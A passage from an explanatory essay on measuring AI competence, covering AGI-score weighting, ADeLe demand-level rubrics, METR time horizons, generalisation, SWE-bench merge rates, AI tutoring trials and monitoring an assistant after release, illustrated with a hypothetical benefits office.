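Regrouping the same test results into different categories can change the total score. GPT-5 got full marks in all five parts of mathematics. If each part became a separate, equally weighted category, its AGI score would rise from 57 to 69 percent. If the three parts of long-term memory storage became categories instead, the score would fall to 47.5 percent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but uses five domains and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability. A chatbot with no sensorimotor ability could not score above 50 percent on that list, however well it reasoned.

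The averaging rule is another choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights a system can collect 9 points for being fast while retaining nothing from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of rules, on the view that a severe deficit in one ability impairs the whole. With n scores s₁ to sₙ, a general formula for such averages is

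average = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise weak abilities more. GPT-5's ten scores give 57 percent at p = 1 and 49 percent at p = 0.5. As p approaches zero, the result falls to zero, because one of the scores is zero.

Using a list made for another purpose, such as psychologists' CHC theory or the Department of Labor's O\*NET, gives some protection because it was not designed to make a language model look good. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that evaluators still choose how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and should disclose those choices. Hendrycks and colleagues disclose theirs. They say that other weights could be reasonable and that the total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside it.

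Readers can use the separate scores to check which conclusions depend on the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The claim that GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4 therefore needs much less defence than the claim that it was 57 percent of the way to AGI.

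## Measuring competence against the demands of a task

A score for one ability still depends on how hard the questions are. If the benefits assistant gets 40 percent for reasoning, the office can't tell whether the model reasons badly or the questions were hard. Capability scales built from leaderboards account for difficulty, but they infer it from other models' scores, so the scale can shift when the set of models changes. Evaluators can avoid this by reading each question and rating how much of each ability it requires. They then place the model on the same scale by finding the level at which it starts to fail.

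The most developed method of this kind is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

### Rating what an item requires

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, one for each demand. Each rubric describes its demand and each level from 0 to "5 and above", with three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.

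The other two, volume and atypicality, cover what makes an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Ten simple additions scored as one item give more chances for error than a single addition, but they take no more skill with numbers. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, tests or web pages. A low rating suggests that the model may have memorised the answer.

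The researchers also record each item's unguessability, the percentage chance that someone who guesses or follows obvious cues will get it wrong. Each of the vendor's four-option questions would have an unguessability of about 75, and a good open question would be close to 100.

Levels on different rubrics are meant to be comparable. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) should be able to answer an item of level l, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate study. The researchers calibrated the levels using education statistics and their own judgment, without giving the items to thousands of people.

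The language model GPT-4o rated one item on one rubric at a time, reasoning in writing and then choosing a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 items. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items for each rubric, with three people rating each item. They discussed ratings that differed by two levels or more and settled smaller differences by majority vote.

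Before the discussion, the human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.7. GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86. In the Nature version, which adds two other models as raters, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83 and a much smaller Llama model reached 0.74. All the human raters had worked on the project, so we know less about whether an outsider, such as a clerk in the benefits office, would read the rubrics the same way.

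### Finding the model's level

The evaluator runs a model on the rated items and plots its success against one demand at a time. An item at level 2 for logic may be at level 5 for medical knowledge, so a failure on it says little about logic. For each level of a demand, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher level. They then fit a curve of the kind used in item response theory:

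P = σ(a(θ − d)).

Here d is the demand level, θ is the model's ability and a is the slope. Unlike in item response theory, d comes from the rubric, and θ comes from this one model's results. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. (Strictly, the researchers use the area under the curve, which is almost the same number if the model gets nearly all of the easiest items right.)

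Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. If we assume a slope of 1.5, it would get 88 percent of items right at level 3, 61 percent at level 4 and 26 percent at level 5.

On a test with 100 items at level 3 and 100 at level 5, the model would score 57 percent. If the evaluator added another 300 items at level 5, the model's score would drop to 38 percent. Its success rates at the two levels would still be 88 and 26 percent, so the curve and the ability of 4.3 wouldn't change. The fitting procedure helps keep both stable by giving every level with at least 100 items the same weight. In the real data, the model averaged 62 percent on 3,785 science items. Zhou and colleagues calculate that including the level 5 items 500 times would push the average below 40 percent and leave the ability at 4.3.

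The benefits office's 92.2 percent and the harbour town's 69 percent also differed because the towns had different mixes of easy and hard letters. A vendor could raise its assistant's average by adding easy questions, but that wouldn't raise the assistant's estimated ability on this scale. The estimate stays the same only if the added questions are like the old ones at their level. If new level 5 questions are harder in a way the rubrics miss, the assistant's success rate at level 5 will fall, and so will its estimated ability.

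### Comparing a model with an item

A model's 18 abilities form its ability profile, and an item's 18 levels form its demand profile. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with four abilities. A model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) attempts an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). It exceeds three of the demands but falls two levels short of the second, so we should expect it to fail for that reason, and improving its fourth ability wouldn't help. With a slope of 1.5, its chance of meeting the second demand is about 5 percent.

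Combining all the gaps into a single probability is harder. The Nature version uses a simple formula that turns each gap into a chance, with a slope of 1, and takes the geometric mean of the chances. In the four-ability example, the chances are 73, 12, 95 and 88 percent. Their mean is 52 percent, which is far too high for an item that the model can't solve without the second ability. Across the real items, this formula ranked likely successes above likely failures fairly well, but its probabilities were often wrong. The researchers got better results from a predictor trained on each model's past successes and failures.

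### What benchmarks really demand

The 16,108 items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which the researchers chose mainly from 2024 conferences. They compared the rated demands with what each benchmark's makers said it measured, and found that many benchmarks didn't measure what their makers claimed or measured other things as well.

A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly every other ability, so a model could fail it for many reasons. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, covered only a narrow range of difficulty in the ability they were meant to test, so they are poor at separating a good model from a slightly better one. Most of the 20 benchmarks demanded almost no spatial reasoning or understanding of other people. These problems are examples of Messick's two threats to validity, measured here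 with numerical scores for each item.

Rated demands can also explain why researchers disagree about whether language models reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the Nature paper, the same model can score above 90 percent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 percent on another because the second test is much more demanding. Both scores are compatible with a single level of ability.

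A predictor given only an item's ratings for volume, atypicality and unguessability had an AUC of 0.74 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.84 for one given all 19 ratings. Length, familiarity and answer format may therefore account for much of what benchmarks measure. But these three ratings partly reflect the others, since harder items also tend to be longer and rarer, and leaving the three out lowered the AUC by only 0.01.

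### Predicting success on new tasks

For each of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict the model's success on an item from the item's 19 ratings. They compared it with two methods that use the item's text, a random forest given the average of the item's word embeddings and a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives average AUCs, weighted toward the more accurate models.

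| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings were no more accurate than the fine-tuned model's, but they were more accurate on unfamiliar material. On benchmarks left out of the training, the predicted probabilities were also closer, off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once the items had ratings, training took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the fine-tuned model.

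Zhou and colleagues came closer to the full set's performance with a simpler method, asking GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 without a rubric. This rating had an AUC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on unfamiliar ones from new benchmarks. The 19 ratings improved on it by only about 0.05 on new benchmarks, and six of them did almost as well as the full set. But a developer can't learn what a model lacks from an overall difficulty rating, which is a stronger reason to keep all 19 than the improvement in AUC. The most useful ratings also differed between families of models, so a short list chosen for one family might suit another badly.

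Microsoft's summary says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy. That figure probably comes from the AUC for GPT-4o, which was 0.88 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.83 on new benchmarks. An AUC also isn't the share of correct predictions.

All 15 models are now old. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, got 84 percent of the items right, and current models would probably fail too few items to learn much from. The battery has few good items above level 5, so estimating a strong model's abilities would mean extending the curve into a region with hardly any data. Predictions for o1 were already worse on new benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.85 on familiar tasks. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics that would divide "5 and above" into levels up to 10, without changing the existing ones. Until someone adds harder items, the results are better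 evidence for the method than for any claim about today's models.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, follows the same reasoning with only one demand, the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve such as

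P = σ(b(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the human time and b is the slope. The time horizon h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 4 hours and an invented slope of 0.7, an agent would complete 67 percent of two-hour tasks and 33 percent of eight-hour ones. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

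The time a person needs for a task looks a lot like the task's volume, which ADeLe treats as a nuisance. METR avoids the worst of this problem by not counting bundles of small tasks as large ones. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks are more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, presents new results for public models. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR found in the update that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR also added tasks that it estimates would take people far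 longer than the old ones.

METR needed the harder tasks because the old ones were almost too easy to measure the latest models. Before the update, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the old set had few very long tasks, and that the estimates of how long those tasks take humans were more often guesses.

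The update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a long horizon on checkable tasks therefore can't necessarily do every other kind of work that takes a person as long.

### Rubrics fixed by their authors

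ADeLe's scale depends on the people who wrote its rubrics, though not on which other models evaluators test. The rubric writers decided which demands to include and how far apart the levels should be. If another team doubled the distance between levels 4 and 5, every strong model's ability score would change, even with the same test results.

Zhou and colleagues can reply that their rubrics are public and that anyone can test them by how well they predict. In the Nature version, they put two other lists through the same procedure. One was Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions into six levels, from recall to evaluation. The other was a list of six common uses of language models, such as summarising and finding information. Each had an AUC of 0.66 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for ADeLe's ratings.

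That is a good reason to prefer these demands to those lists, but it doesn't justify the spacing of the levels. A decision tree uses only whether a rating is above or below some value, so stretching the scale without changing the order wouldn't change its predictions. The researchers want level 6 to mean twice the demand of level 3. The evidence so far supports saying that one item demands more than another, but not that it demands twice as much.

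### Demands that rise together

Some demands usually occur together in the items tested. Forming new concepts, for example, correlated above 0.8 with two other demands. The selection rule excludes items on which another demand is higher than the one being measured, but keeps those on which another is equal. Suppose every level 4 logic item in the battery also requires level 4 abstraction. A model that is good at logic and poor at abstraction would fail these items, so its measured ability for logic would be low. If the evaluator replaced them with items that required only logic, the model's measured ability would go up.

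Changing the number of items at each level therefore doesn't affect the measured ability, but changing what else those items require can. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They point out that even when two demands correlate at 0.8, some items can be high on one and low on the other, and they recommend collecting more items that load on only a few demands. Evaluators who don't yet have such items should be cautious about attributing a failure to one of two demands that usually rise together.

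### Half the time is often not enough

Few people would buy an assistant that gets half of its letters wrong. Ruth wanted at least 9 replies in 10 to be correct and Samir 99 in 100, so the level at which a model succeeds half the time isn't the level at which either of them could use it. For a required rate r, the highest usable level is

d = θ − ln(r / (1 − r)) / a.

The table applies this to two invented models, with letters whose other demands are easy to meet.

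| Success rate needed | Model A (ability 4.3, slope 1.5) | Model B (ability 4.0, slope 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Level 4.3 | Level 4.0 |
| 90% (Ruth) | Level 2.8 | Level 3.3 |
| 99% (Samir) | Level 1.2 | Level 2.5 |

Model A has the higher ability, but both Ruth and Samir should choose Model B, because its success rate stays high until just below its limit. They might buy the wrong model if the published results gave each model's ability without its slope.

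The same calculation gives much shorter time horizons when the required success rate is higher. With a slope of 0.7, an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50 percent has a horizon of about one hour at 80 percent and two and a half minutes at 99 percent.

The 50 percent convention is defensible because evaluators can measure that point well. The curve is steepest there, so a small error in the success rate hardly changes the estimated level. For Model A, measuring 49 percent instead of 50 shifts the estimate by 0.03, while measuring 98 percent instead of 99 shifts it by nearly 0.5. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, but not 99 percent ones, because it says they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. So 50 percent is a sensible point for comparing models and tracking progress. Samir would still have to test the assistant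 on several hundred easy letters, because the formula assumes the curve keeps its shape far from the middle.

### Human time and machine difficulty

The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success depended only on how long tasks take people, it would have had roughly even chances on nearly all of them. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

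The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data from before the November update in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The analyst's choices also affect the horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

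The trend is more reliable than the individual figures, because an error that affects all the models alike doesn't change how fast the horizon grows. ErnestScribbler's estimate of the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The trend could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

A horizon is also easier to interpret than "level 4.3", and METR presents it as a measure for a particular set of tasks. Those tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work. This gap is a strong objection to using a horizon as a forecast for ordinary jobs, but a weaker objection to using it to compare models on METR's own tasks.

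The time a clerk takes to read a letter would be a poor basis for the benefits office to sort its mail. A clerk may need twenty minutes to read a six-page account of a tenant's troubles that contains one simple question, and two minutes to read a short note about how a second job affects two benefits. Yet the short note could well be harder for the assistant. If the office had a language model rate both letters for logic, knowledge and volume, it could better judge which one to send to a clerk.

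## Whether competence carries over to new contexts

If the benefits office sorts its letters by how demanding they are for the assistant, it is counting on the assistant to do about as well on tomorrow's letters as it did on similar ones in the past. Researchers use the term "generalisation" for success on cases outside the training or test data. How much the office can rely on generalisation depends on what has changed.

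| What changes | Example | Why an earlier result may not hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs, but not their kind | Next week's letters about housing support | Chance, if the test was a fair sample |
| The combination of familiar parts | A letter about two benefits, after tests on each alone | The assistant may handle both rules but not their interaction |
| The language or format | A letter in Turkish, or a photographed form | The assistant may misread the letter before it gets to the rules |
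| The length of the task | A three-year case instead of one letter | Small errors accumulate |
| The users | Tenants type their own questions | They may leave out facts that a clerk would include |
| The world | A new time limit for appeals | The old answers are no longer right |

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) introduced GenBench, a taxonomy of generalisation research in natural language processing (NLP), and classified more than 400 papers by their motivation, the type of generalisation they test, the kind of shift between two sets of data, the source of that shift, and the stage of building or testing a model at which it occurs. Suppose the vendor fine-tunes the assistant on the benefits office's letters and then tests it on letters from the harbour town. The shift has a natural source, since nobody rewrote the letters, and it occurs between fine-tuning and testing.

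Three of GenBench's five categories describe shifts in data. As language models became products, researchers also began to study changes in how people use them, such as giving them longer tasks. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will complete only about 37 percent of hundred-step tasks. Several changes can also happen at once. If the harbour town's tenants write to the assistant directly, in Turkish, about seasonal work, a poor result won't show which change caused it.

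### What people expect after seeing one answer

People usually try a model on a few questions and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 of these guesses in an online survey for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

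For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A BERT model trained to predict which pairs would change someone's estimate did so fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates more often than a right one (46 percent of the time compared with 32).

Many of these guesses would have been sensible about a person. Someone who can work out how much of an extra $100 a household will spend, for example, can presumably do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B answered such an economics question correctly and failed at basic arithmetic. It also solved one football puzzle about players swapping positions and failed on another with almost the same wording.

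Mistaken guesses matter because they determine what people use a model for. Vafa and colleagues write a model's success rate in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f),

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of use that goes to question x. Because h depends on the model, a model that can do strictly more may have a lower success rate in use.

Suppose the office's old assistant could answer only the 60 letters a week about housing support. The clerks knew this and gave it nothing else, so it was always right. A new assistant can also answer the 20 difficult letters a week about appeals, but it gets the 20 simple ones about changes of address wrong. Clerks who see it handle appeals will probably trust it with addresses too, and its success rate will drop to 80 percent. The office gains 20 correct replies and 20 wrong ones, so it is worse off if a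 wrong reply does more harm than a correct one does good.

The researchers compared the predicted human beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. When they weighted right and wrong answers equally, the beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569. When they chose weights to suit a user who relies on a model only if at least 99 percent confident, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the gap between first and last is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 pairs of questions and a model of people's beliefs. At this setting, the score depends almost entirely on people's predicted confidence about questions the model gets wrong, which averaged a little over 60 percent for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The result is stronger evidence that people have trouble spotting where any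 of these models will fail than it is that the strongest models mislead them most.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Teachers can test a student's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this observation to define when exams written for people are valid tests of models.

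They define an interpretation f of a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and write f\* for the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, no person could answer all the keystone questions correctly while misunderstanding the concept. But a model that can go wrong in ways people don't could do so. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the same name. The benefits assistant would show it if it correctly stated that tenants have 30 days to appeal but regularly accepted appeals that arrived on day 37.

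The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the definitions were right 94.2 percent of the time. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing new ones that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models got about 28 percent of the classifications wrong, and 40 percent of each of the other two tasks. The paper gives the classification error rate as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that guessing scores 1. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

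*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It criticises the study for having no human comparison group and for doubling error rates. The lack of a comparison group is a serious problem, because the study's argument assumes that people who can define a concept correctly rarely misapply it, and the researchers support this only with examples. The criticism about doubling is partly right. The post halves all three rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the classification rate, so 40 percent is the actual error rate on the other two tasks.

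The researchers anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test, so they also required some correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, and found that this helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model with a 93 percent chance of getting each question right would pass that test less than half the time.

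The models in the study are now old, but more recent work has found similar gaps on some tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story believes with how well they use that belief to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, models were 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points worse at using the belief than at recognising it. A Llama model recognised it 99.4 percent of the time but used it correctly 27.5 percent of the time. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, one model was better at using the belief. Different prompting recovered part of the loss, so some of the missing competence was already in the weights. An office that tests whether its assistant can state a rule should therefore also test whether it can apply the rule, without assuming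 that it can't.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programmers submit a change to a shared project as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified replaces their judgment with automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much this substitution matters. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests.

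The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34 percent counts as 50. Even after this adjustment, the rates were on average 24 points below the models' benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before it. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the original problem.

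An earlier and smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the programmers' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the 15 changes METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so this is weak evidence about changes that pass tests. METR estimated that those four would take a person an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours. A change that was not ready to merge might therefore still have saved time.

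Both studies kept the code the same and changed only the definition of success, so the results don't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. METR points out that the models had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better prompts might fix many of the faults. A company that wants to merge changes without further work still needs the maintainers' figure rather than the benchmark's.

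Automated tests can also be too strict, like the hidden ones that required a parameter named "edit_only". OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this happens because programmers write tests to check one particular change. METR looked for this error and found that the tests had rejected valid solutions to only one of 27 problems. Its sample came from a version of the benchmark that people had already screened for unfair tests, so the rate could be higher elsewhere.

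*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post about METR's results, reports that the 50 percent time horizon also fell, from 50 minutes to 8, when the stricter standard of maintainers' approval replaced the tests. METR found weak evidence that approval rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only the best models of their time.

Results in actual work can change within a year. METR reported in 2025 that experienced programmers had worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models could pass the tests on 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report*, newer models seemed to be speeding programmers up, but the effect had become harder to measure, partly because many programmers now had agents working on several tasks at once.

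### AI tutors in three settings

A model that can solve and explain a mathematics problem may still fail to teach anyone, just as medical chatbots that recognised illnesses didn't help the public recognise them. Three randomised trials measured what students learned. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports one in Tennessee, and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports one in higher education.

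| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | 19 universities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khanmigo, the AI tutor in Khan Academy | Tools that each instructor designed |
| Students | 1,763 in 12 junior secondary schools | Remedial mathematics groups in 18 middle schools | 7,200, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses |
| How they used it | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned | Alone, by choosing to send a message during practice | As the instructor decided |
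| Compared with | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | The same kind of course before it had the tools |
| Effect on test scores, in standard deviations (SD) | +0.26 over eight weeks of lessons | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | +0.32 in a course |

An effect of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The studies don't show that AI tutors work better in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee, because the tools, the teachers' role, the students and the comparison groups all differed. The effects are also uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.03 to 0.49 for Sierra Leone and 0.06 to 0.59 for the universities.

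The Tennessee records suggest that the effect was small partly because students made little use of Khanmigo. Almost every student tried it, but the median student sent it messages on only a third of practice days, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low find that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, so the practice itself may have produced most of them.

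Li and colleagues credit their better result to instructors who designed tools for their own classes. That is plausible, but the trial had no comparison class with a centrally designed tool and was too small to show which of the instructors' designs worked. A 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, described by Oreopoulos and Low, provides cleaner evidence that design matters. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

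Even within one trial, the effect may differ between students. In Sierra Leone, it was 0.195 SD larger for each standard deviation increase in a student's starting score. If that relationship is linear, the effect was only about 0.06 SD for a student who started one standard deviation below average. A school for struggling students can therefore expect less than the trial's overall effect.

*StudentBench* (2026) tested tutoring more directly by randomly assigning students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a test based on the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. It found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring, defined as a difference of less than 0.25 SD of the gains. The AI tutors had only simple prompts for planning lessons and talking to students. The result supports a claim about what AI can teach students who are assigned to tutoring, but a school can't use it to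 predict how many students will ask for help when an AI tutor is available but optional.

### Forecasting success case by case

If average results carry over poorly to a new context, an office can try to predict which individual cases will go well. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a research programme with this aim. It defines predictability as how well people can anticipate key outcomes of using AI, such as performance and safety, and holds that a more predictable system is better, other things being equal.

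Suppose two assistants each get 90 percent of letters right. One fails only on letters from self-employed people, and the other fails at random. If the office uses the first assistant, it can give the letters from self-employed people to clerks, but it can't do this with the second because nobody knows which letters it will get wrong.

To use forecasts, the office needs a second program that estimates the chance p of a correct reply before anyone sends it. It could train this program on past letters and clerks' marks, using features such as the number of benefits involved. If a clerk can write a correct reply at cost k, and a wrong reply costs c, the office should hand the letter to a clerk when (1 − p) · c is greater than k, which means

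p < 1 − k/c.

If a clerk's reply costs 5 and an error costs 100, the office should hand over every letter with a forecast below 95 percent. The table shows how this would work for 1,000 letters.

| Forecast | Letters | Expected errors if the assistant replies | Who replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 700 | 7 | Assistant |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | Clerk |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | Clerk |

The assistant's seven errors cost 700 and the clerks' 300 replies cost 1,500, for a total of 2,200. The total would be 7,700 if the assistant handled everything and 5,000 if the clerks did.

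These savings depend on the forecast probabilities being accurate. If the assistant gets only 95 percent of the first group right, it will make 35 errors and the total cost will rise to 5,000, no better than using clerks for everything. An error of four percentage points is about average for ADeLe's predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks. A forecasting program can also fail for the same reason as the assistant. If neither has encountered letters about seasonal work, the program may give high forecasts for exactly the letters the assistant gets wrong. The harbour town would have to check the forecasts on its own letters before relying on them.

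### Monitoring after release

Once the assistant is in use, the office can test whether its claim still holds by having clerks mark a random sample of real replies. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a tenant who is wrongly told that a deadline has passed may give up. If unusual letters are rare, the clerks can mark extra replies to them and weight each kind of letter by its share of the post, so the overall rate stays accurate.

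Suppose the office claims that 95 percent of replies are correct and marks 50 a week, so it expects two or three errors. If it raises an alarm at six, it will have about two false alarms a year, but in any one week it has only a 38 percent chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled to 10 percent. If it combines four weeks and raises an alarm at 17 errors in 200 replies, the chance of noticing rises to almost 80 percent, and the chance of a false alarm is about 2 percent. But if the assistant answers 300 letters a week, it will send about 60 extra wrong replies during those four weeks. For letters where an error could cause a family to lose its home, a clerk should read the reply before it goes out.

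Drift is a gradual change in results or in the cases behind them. To find its cause, the office can compare the new marks with those from its monthly rerun of the same old letters, which uses the regulations that applied when those letters arrived.

| Results on the old letters | Results on new letters | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse | Worse | The product has changed |
| Unchanged | Worse overall, but unchanged for each kind of letter | The mix of letters has changed |
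| Unchanged | Worse for at least one kind | The rules have changed, or those letters have become harder in some other way |

Products often change during use. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial. During the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed its tutor in January 2026 to open automatically. Both trials therefore measured more than one version of a product, which is closer to what schools use but makes it harder to say which version produced the effect.

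The office should decide beforehand what would make it withdraw a claim. An alarm from the weekly marking is one reason, and a new model or regulation is another, even if nobody has found an error yet. Withdrawing the claim means that the old evidence no longer covers the present system and conditions, though the assistant may still be competent. The office can often withdraw only part of the claim. If only the appeal deadline has changed, clerks can take over letters about appeals until the assistant has passed a test on the new rule, while the assistant continues to answer questions about child allowances.

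### Inferring future transfer from past transfer

A vendor might argue that its assistant has worked in nine towns, so it will probably work in a tenth. A classic formula for this kind of inference, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the probability of another success after s successes in n trials at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

For nine successes in nine towns, the rule gives 10/11, or about 91 percent. It assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the first town, and that the tenth town is as typical as the other nine. The second assumption fails if the vendor sold first to towns with simple letters and the tenth is the harbour town.

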